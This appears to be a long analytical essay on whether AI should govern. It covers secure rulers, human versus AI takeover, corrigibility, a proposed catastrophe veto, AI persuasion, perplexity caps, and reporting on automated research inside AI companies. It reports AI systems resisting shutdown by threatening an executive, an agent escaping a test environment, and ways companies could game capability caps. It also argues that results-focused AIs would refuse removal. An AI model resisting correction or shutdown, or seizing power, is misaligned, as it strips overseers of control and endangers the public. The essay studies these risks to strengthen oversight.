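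### Whether a safe ruler would be generous

Some participants in online discussions of AI take a more hopeful view of unconditional security. They point out that every dictator in history has had to worry about losing power and dying violently, and trace much of the cruelty of dictatorships to that fear. On this view, a ruler whom AI had made completely safe would not need purges, secret police or informers. AI would also make the ruler so rich that kindness would cost almost nothing. Even a ruler who wished other people only slightly more good than harm could tell the AI to give them good lives.

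Tom Davidson makes a similar but more cautious point in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He expects people who seize power to be unusually narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative (the "dark triad" traits). But he thinks such people often do harm as a means to something else, and a world leader with extremely advanced technology would have less need to, so they might behave better once their power was secure.

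The evidence on frightened dictators gives this argument some support. Ceaușescu's regime would have needed fewer informers if he had been sure of his position. The arithmetic is also plausible, since if AI raised world output a hundredfold, a ruler could give everyone twice today's average income using 2 per cent of that output.

However, the argument assumes that rulers are cruel mainly because they are afraid or want something that abundance could supply. King Leopold II of Belgium wanted money. He ran the Congo Free State as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, and his agents used hostages, mutilation and murder to make people collect rubber, even though the Congolese could not threaten him in Brussels. If machines could have done the work, he might have left them alone.

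Louis XIV of France is a harder case. In 1685, at the height of his power, he banned Protestant worship, expelled pastors, ordered children baptised as Catholics, and sentenced men to the galleys for trying to flee. About 200,000 Protestants escaped anyway and took their skills to his enemies. French Protestants had rebelled in the 1620s, but by 1685 they were no danger to him. He wanted a kingdom with one religion, which more security would have made easier to achieve. No amount of wealth could have satisfied both him and the people he persecuted, because a ruler who wants obedience, worship or revenge has to get it from other people.

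The argument also depends on who becomes the ruler. Suppose one person in a hundred would be cruel even when secure in power. If such people are ten times as likely as others to seize power, they will make up 9 per cent of rulers. If they are fifty times as likely, they will make up 34 per cent. Most secure rulers would then be tolerable, but a one-in-three chance of a cruel ruler whom nobody can remove is a terrible risk.

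Fear restrains rulers as well as provoking them, so a perfectly safe ruler would also be free to commit abuses that were once too risky. Even if the ruler were generous, people would depend on that generosity and could not stop the ruler from withdrawing it.

### Whether an AI ruler needs security

Olson's argument for secure rulers assumes that they are selfish, but an AI whose goal was the people's welfare would not be. It would have reason to build a canal that would benefit people for fifty years, even if another government were taking over next spring. Like any government, it would need some continuity to finish what it started, but it would not need to be safe from removal. Security would improve the conduct only of an AI that wanted something for itself, and that is the kind of AI people would most want to be able to remove.

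An AI that does not need security might still try to get it, because almost any goal, including a good one, is easier to achieve in office. In the vaccine example, suppose an AI ruler wants to save lives, and the voters are about to dismiss it so that they can release the virus. If it cares only about results, it should refuse to go, because three million people will die if it leaves. Davidson writes that "all consequentialists want to take over", meaning all agents that judge actions purely by their results.

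There is some experimental evidence of resistance. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company and let them discover that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. The experiment shows that an AI can resist without anyone telling it to, but it is weak evidence of how often a current system would, because the researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options and the models are now old.

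Besides good values, an AI that accepts removal must therefore have what researchers call corrigibility, a disposition to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off even when it thinks they are wrong. If an AI ruler were reliably corrigible, its makers' mistakes would no longer be permanent, and much of the case against trying AI rule would disappear.

If voters can dismiss an AI ruler, much of the case for having one disappears, because they can remove it and then release the vaccine it had blocked. An AI that voters can remove is an unusual kind of elected government. If only a president or a company's engineers can correct the AI, they are the real rulers, and its obedience makes their power more secure.

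*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a superintelligence that protects democracy, which faces the same dilemma. It must disobey anyone who orders it to end elections, including its owners, so it has to be incorrigible on that point. If its designers have defined democracy badly, nobody can fix the definition. Perhaps nobody could replace democracy with something better, either. One commenter suggests first building a corrigible AI researcher and asking it to design the incorrigible guardian. That might well produce a better design, but people would then have to trust the researcher and whoever instructed it.

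### Human takeover and AI takeover

Davidson leans towards thinking that it would be less bad for an AI acting for itself to seize power than for a person with obedient AI to do so, though he calls his essay a rough research note and is unsure of its conclusions. He observes that today's models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour and can watch an AI far more closely than a society can watch its members.

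But he is comparing the kind of AI that would seize power with the kind of person who would, and both are probably worse than average. Suppose we could score values on a single scale, where higher is better and people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Future AIs average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because we know much less about them. If only those below −1 would seize power, the people who did so would average −1.5 and the AIs −2.8, so the AIs that seized power would be worse even though AIs have better values on average.

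Davidson thinks this picture is partly misleading, because an agent's willingness to seize power depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on how good its long-term goals are. Training might give an AI good goals without making it corrigible. If seizing power were unrelated to an AI's other values, the AIs that did so would still average 1, well above the people. The comparison therefore depends on how strongly bad values and a willingness to seize power are correlated in AI, and there have been no cases to learn this from.

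| Consideration in Davidson's essay | Which takeover it makes look worse |
|---|---|
| People who seize power may be sadistic or vengeful | Human |
| People are more likely to make huge, stupid mistakes | Human, unless they follow AI advice |
| An AI takeover would mean that alignment had at least partly failed | AI |
| Developers may train future AI mainly to complete tasks, with much less training in kindness | AI |
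| An AI might value things that seem worthless to people | AI, though he thinks this unlikely |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people there had earlier concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average than an AI takeover. One good reason is that nearly every human ruler would want some people to exist, if only to have subjects, while an AI with strange goals might have no use for anyone. But a ruler who enjoys cruelty could make people's lives worse than death.

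The two kinds of takeover can also happen together. A person who seizes power with an AI army has to trust the army, and once the human officers are gone, nobody is left to restrain it. The AI could easily take power from the people who started the coup.

An AI seizing power for itself and an owner using AI to seize power would both be catastrophes by the definition used here, because both bring a lasting loss of freedom. But measures against one can make the other more likely. Training AI to obey its owner without question reduces the risk that it will seize power for itself, but makes it more useful to an owner who wants to seize power.

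Davidson's pessimism about AIs that seize power should not be applied to an AI that accepts power lawfully, because that AI need not have broken any rule. If the tests were good, voters could expect an AI closer to the average than to those that seize power. But an AI that planned to seize power might pass the tests too.

### Relying on "the good guys"

Some people in AI safety hope to avoid all these outcomes by making sure careful people build the most powerful AI first. Scott Alexander defended a plan of this kind in "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that employees who think their AI company is being reckless should resign and warn the public. Alexander wants to keep what he calls plan C possible. Under this plan, the companies that take alignment most seriously would race ahead, pause together when their AI was about to become truly dangerous,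 make one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Alexander on 28 November with medium confidence in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He compares Alexander's plan C with a crudely nationalistic call for America to win the AI race. He finds plan C much more thoughtful but considers the two basically the same in practice. In his view, the reasoning behind both is that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore build it first.

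Buterin bases his objection on an essay Alexander wrote in the 2010s, which distinguished asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks plan C abandons the ideal of relying on asymmetric weapons, because a two-year lead in AI would be as useful to a fanatic as to a philanthropist. He adds that many of history's worst conflicts were between two sides with sincere and reasonable ideals, so being sure of one's good intentions is a poor guide. He believes that the AI scene around San Francisco has moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, and that this shift underlies both the crude and the refined case for racing.

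Selectorate theory gives a reason to worry about small coalitions even if their members are decent people. Leaders who need the support of millions have to offer those people something. A company that carried out plan C would need the agreement of only a few hundred employees and perhaps two or three rival companies when it chose the values of the most powerful system on Earth. Until then it would still depend on customers, chip suppliers and governments, but the plan works only if the company's lead is large enough for that small group to decide.

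Alexander, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), answers that he would much rather have everyone, including governments, agree to pause. His second choice is a pause among the most careful companies, and he accepts that they may fail to arrange one. This is a fair reply to the charge that he prefers a small coalition. If reckless companies will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, it is better for careful companies to be ahead of them, and resigning in protest could leave only reckless ones in the race.

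But the reply works only for companies that really are the careful ones, and outsiders cannot easily check which those are. If four rivals each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong, and all four will race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's warning that plan C could create mistrust even among the companies that care about safety. That mistrust would endanger the pause, the part of the plan meant to make the racing safe. If the pause depended on three companies, each with an 80 per cent chance of keeping the agreement, it would hold only about half the time.

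## Ways to limit catastrophic error without giving up elections

Outsiders cannot easily tell which AI companies are careful, and voters often misjudge their leaders, so people need protections that still work when whoever is in charge is reckless or mistaken. Three questions help in judging such a protection. Does it reduce irreversible errors? Can people revoke it in practice as well as in law? Who could capture it for their own ends? Making a rule harder to repeal helps it restrain a majority, but if nobody can repeal it, any mistakes in it become permanent.

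### Limits that democracies already place on themselves

Many constitutions prevent an ordinary majority from removing certain rights. In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compare the rights in constitutions with what governments do. They find that writing down individual rights such as free speech makes little measurable difference to whether governments respect them. The rights to form parties and unions and to practise a religion seem to have more effect, because they create organisations that can defend those rights.

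Some decisions require a supermajority. If the law required two-thirds support for anything irreversible, the vaccine release would fail without an AI's involvement, since only 60 per cent of voters favour it. But the rule would also block a safe vaccine that had 60 per cent support and would save 30,000 lives a year. It would also give great power to whoever decides what counts as irreversible.

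A supermajority rule did not save German democracy. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, needed two-thirds of the votes in parliament and passed by 444 to 94. The police had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the building. But because the Centre Party and several smaller parties supported the act, it would still have passed if every absent deputy had come and voted no.

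Other rules require a second vote. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. The delay is useful if tempers cool or new evidence arrives. In Athens, a second debate saved Mytilene but another enlarged the Sicilian expedition, so the second vote needs a better basis than the first.

Courts have sometimes protected voters' ability to remove their leaders. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that would have let a popular president, Álvaro Uribe, seek a third term, and he left office that August. But judges can share the majority's fears. In 1944 the United States Supreme Court upheld the order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast, part of a policy under which the government interned about 120,000 people.

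Protections seem to work best together. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, 190 members of parliament got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end it. He gave way within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him four months later. Cases like this are good evidence that courts and parliaments can stop a grab for power, but much weaker evidence that they can stop honest technical mistakes, about which judges know no more than voters do.

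Independent central banks are the closest precedent for letting experts make a decision. A parliament typically sets a goal, such as low inflation, and appoints governors for fixed terms. The governors can raise interest rates even if ministers object. The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without visibly slower growth or higher unemployment. Another economist, Adam Posen, replied that a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation might explain both the independence and the low inflation.

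Legal independence does not guarantee that a central bank will control inflation. Germany's central bank gained it in 1922, and the country's hyperinflation peaked the next year. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in under two years, and in October 2022 official inflation passed 85 per cent. Central banks can also change a wrong interest rate at their next meeting, an advantage that a guardian against catastrophes would lack.

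### AI as an aid to deliberation

An AI can help people decide without deciding for them. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who grounded legitimate government in free discussion. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). In a series of experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, small groups discussed divisive questions of public policy through the machine:

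1. Each member wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one.
4. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the machine revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views tended to move closer together, and the revised statements reflected the majority's view while giving weight to the minority's criticisms. The researchers got similar results from an online citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

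A 56 per cent preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were not professionals. More importantly, the machine is designed to find agreement and does not check facts. If the Athenians had used it before sailing to Sicily, it would have summarised opinions based on the envoys' false report. In the vaccine example, it might find that grieving parents and worried opponents could all accept a year of tests. That would be very useful, but the machine could not determine whether the virus would regain its strength.

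Revel and Pénigaud describe Polis and Remesh, tools that work on a similar principle. The platforms collect people's statements, ask other participants to rate them, and pick out those that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Governments in several parts of the world have used such platforms. Language models can also process long, free-form answers, which the older methods handle badly.

Revel and Pénigaud want people to treat the resulting summaries as compasses that show possible directions without fixing a route. They mention Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which a computer briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern. The Habermas Machine already predicts how people will rank statements, and other researchers have proposed simulating whole citizens' assemblies. A government could be tempted to use such predictions instead of consulting people.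 Even if the predictions were accurate, nobody would have had the chance to hear an argument and change their mind.

### Advice that is too persuasive

Voters can reject an AI adviser's advice, but the AI may be very good at persuading them to accept it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders who had strong incentives to win. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The shifts in the table are relative to those of people who chatted about something non-political.

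| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

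Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

That could help voters, who often lack facts, if the information is true. But an earlier study of AI persuasion, published in 2025 by some of the same researchers, found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A voter who receives 300 words of plausible claims every few seconds can't check many of them.

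An AI might also persuade people covertly by slightly slanting the answers it gives as an everyday assistant. Even a small effect would matter if tens of millions of people used the same assistant. If a one-point shift carried over into votes, it could turn a defeat by 50.5 to 49.5 into a victory by the same margin.

An official adviser would speak openly and with the government's prestige behind it, so whoever writes its instructions could gain great influence over elections. The law could require the government to publish those instructions and give the opposition an equally capable model. It could also limit the adviser to short messages at a human pace during campaigns. The experiment suggests that these limits would remove most of the AI's advantage, but voters would also get less information from it.

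### A catastrophe veto

Some voters will ignore even excellent advice, so a country might give an AI a narrow power to block decisions. A workable version could have these rules:

1. Parliament lists the kinds of project that the veto covers, such as releases of self-spreading organisms. The AI cannot add to the list, which excludes elections, taxes and ordinary laws.
2. The AI may block a listed project if it estimates at least a 1 per cent chance that the project will kill 100,000 people or more, and if nobody could recall the project once it had begun. It must publish its estimate and its reasons.
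3. The block lasts one year, during which independent scientists test the forecast in sealed laboratories.
4. Two-thirds of parliament can lift the block at any time. After a year it ends, the voters decide by a simple majority, and the AI cannot block the same project again.

Britain's House of Lords is the precedent for a temporary block. It can delay most bills by about a year but cannot stop them permanently.

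The one-year limit matters because most vetoes may be mistaken, even if the AI is good at its job. For example, the country might consider 100 listed projects over a century, two of which would each kill three million people. The other 98 would each save 30,000 lives a year for twenty years, until something better replaced them. If the AI blocked 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the safe ones, it would issue 11.6 vetoes on average, and 9.8 of them would be wrong.

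| Length of each block | Chance that scientists confirm a real danger in time | Deaths prevented | Deaths from blocking safe projects | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30% | 1.6 million | 0.1 million | 1.5 million |
| One year | 80% | 4.3 million | 0.3 million | 4.0 million |
| Permanent | Not needed | 5.4 million | 5.9 million | −0.5 million |

A permanent veto prevents the most disasters but does more harm than good, because nobody ever corrects its false alarms. The one-year veto does well because people use the time to find out who is right. If the scientists also wrongly rejected one in ten of the safe projects they reviewed, the one-year veto would still save about 3.5 million lives.

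With these figures, the one-year veto is worth having if more than about one in 700 listed projects is dangerous. If parliament extended the list to ordinary medicines and building projects, the share of dangerous projects could easily fall below that, and the delays would then kill more people than the veto saved.

The AI would also miss one dangerous project in ten, and regulators might stop looking hard at anything it had let through. If they had been catching 95 per cent of dangerous projects by themselves, relying on the AI would make the country less safe. To avoid this, they would have to keep reviewing every project as if the AI did not exist.

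The calculation assumes that voters reject a project once scientists have confirmed the danger. If they hear the results and still vote for the release, this veto will not save the three million. A stronger veto would save them, but it would also make the AI's errors final. When a majority's decision endangers other people, a court has better grounds than an AI for stopping the project, and judges can consider the AI's forecast.

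The company that trains the AI could use the veto to hold up a competitor's vaccine, and a government could add its opponents' projects to the list. Sweden's rule would help prevent the second abuse, since parliament would have to approve any addition twice, with an election in between. Parliament could also ask for forecasts from several companies' models, though the models' errors may be correlated.

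Whether people can overrule the AI depends on who enforces the block. A vote in parliament may change nothing if the AI controls the laboratory doors, but a human regulator who enforces the block by withholding a licence can issue it as soon as parliament votes. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that control requires a person who can notice when something is badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo what it has done. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. McKee also wants proof that somebody has used or tested the means of stopping the system. Parliament could test its power to overrule the AI each year by lifting a practice block and checking that the regulator, the laboratory and the AI all comply.

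### Fixed terms of AI authority

A country could go further and give an AI full control of one field, such as epidemic policy, for five years. People could then see how it governs before deciding whether to continue. The fixed term would also limit the damage from an AI that governs badly, but only if the AI makes no irreversible decisions and gives up control when the term ends.

Governments often extend temporary powers. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and it was still in force more than forty years later because successive presidents renewed it. Renewal is too easy when it takes one signature and attracts little attention. A fixed term for an AI should therefore end automatically unless parliament debates the renewal, hears from opponents, and votes in favor, perhaps by a supermajority.

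The evidence on persuasion is a reason to keep the AI out of the debate over its renewal. An AI that shifts opinions more than champion debaters do could probably win renewal, even if it argued only because it sincerely believed it governs well. It could publish its record and answer questions from parliament, but people should make the case for keeping it.

### Keeping the skill of governing

An AI's term in government can formally end when no people are able to take over. If 8 per cent of the officials who have governed without AI leave each year, and their successors learn the job alongside one, 43 per cent of the original group will remain after ten years and 19 per cent after twenty. Those who stay may also lose some of their skill.

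Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that doctors at four Polish clinics lost skill after they began using AI to help spot growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall. But it compared only the three months before and after the introduction, and an AI government might last for decades.

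The same problem affects people who stay in charge and only supervise. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI weakens the critical judgement that supervision requires, and that developers tell users to double-check results while giving them almost no way to do so. They want developers to treat the needs of human overseers as being as important as the abilities of AI agents.

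Approving plans also gives officials little practice in making them. An official who has read a hundred epidemic plans written by an AI may never have had to choose between closing schools and closing factories with half the figures missing. Good results make the loss of skill harder to notice, because no crisis exposes it, and a finance minister will ask why the state pays people for work the AI does better.

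Airlines deal with a similar problem by having pilots use simulators to practise emergencies they will rarely meet in the air. A government could run similar drills and also have officials handle a random tenth of reversible decisions without AI. Each year one province might manage its hospitals and budget without AI. Some of those decisions would be worse, and the province would need compensation. The country would also have to keep its own statisticians and virologists, because ministers who take power back need facts that do not come from the system they are replacing.

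### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

All these arrangements work only while people can still judge what an AI proposes. If no virologist can understand the forecast, a year of testing may achieve little. One response is to limit how capable AI becomes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed on 30 November 2026 that companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and should pass each limit only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

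In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment.

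Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, says it amounts to having no limits at all. That is fair of a limit without a number, but a movable limit might still restrain companies if someone outside them decides when to move it. If the companies decide for themselves, they are likely to loosen it whenever it starts to cost them money.

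OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, or token, in a vast amount of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then measure how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. A lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a certain figure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,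 quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it has drawbacks, which other rules would have to make up for. Loss measures only the result of pretraining, not of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

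Pretraining loss doesn't fully measure a model's capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic sees two problems with limiting pretraining: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

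In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap might slow AI progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52 per cent of the speed of the best models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, two years of progress would take almost four years under a cap, with a statistical uncertainty range of 2.7 to 5.7 years. Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to those companies, especially if they respond to the cap by putting all their effort into other methods.

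Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, so it would pass any limit even if it were very capable at everything else. Auditors would notice that trick immediately, but they might miss a subtler one, and sometimes it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as manipulation.

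Larsen and colleagues also worry about an "overhang". While the cap is in force, researchers would keep discovering better training methods but not use them. Someone could steal these methods, or a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once and leap ahead. To prevent this, Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on training methods. They still favour the cap as it stands, provided an independent body judges compliance, because the cap would buy time and set a standard that people could improve.

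Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but a cap could still help. Even halving the speed of progress would give people more time to learn how to check an AI's advice. A cap is also much easier to revoke than a handover. The greater danger is that companies revoke it too soon, or that the largest ones design it to hold back smaller rivals.

### Reports on automation inside AI companies

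Voters and parliaments cannot respond to a loss of control they do not know about, and it could begin inside the companies that build AI. Apollo Research argued in 2025 that the most advanced future systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside those companies, because the companies gain so much from using them to speed up their own research.

The automation of AI research seems to be moving quickly. Hobbhahn (2026), Apollo's chief executive, writes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by the end of September 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The think tank IFP reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

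Apollo wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated, and Mowshowitz stresses that Apollo wants this to happen quickly. The reports would have to be frequent. On Anthropic's figures, a yearly report published in February would have put Claude's share at under 1 per cent, and the share would have passed 25 per cent before officials saw the next one.

They would not learn much from one percentage, however, because an AI that leads 26 per cent of projects might be tidying up code or designing its own successor. A more useful report would also cover how researchers spend their time, which decisions need a person's approval, and how often an AI has tried to get round its controls. McKee proposes publishing two "clocks", how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check. If a company produced a new version every two weeks and needed six weeks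 to check each one, it would be relying on three versions' worth of unchecked work.

Reports alone don't prevent catastrophic mistakes, and companies would have a reason to make their figures look reassuring, so an outside body needs to see the work. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and whether models do so when the company uses them internally. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. But the access is voluntary and temporary, so a government that wanted lasting oversight would have to require it by law.
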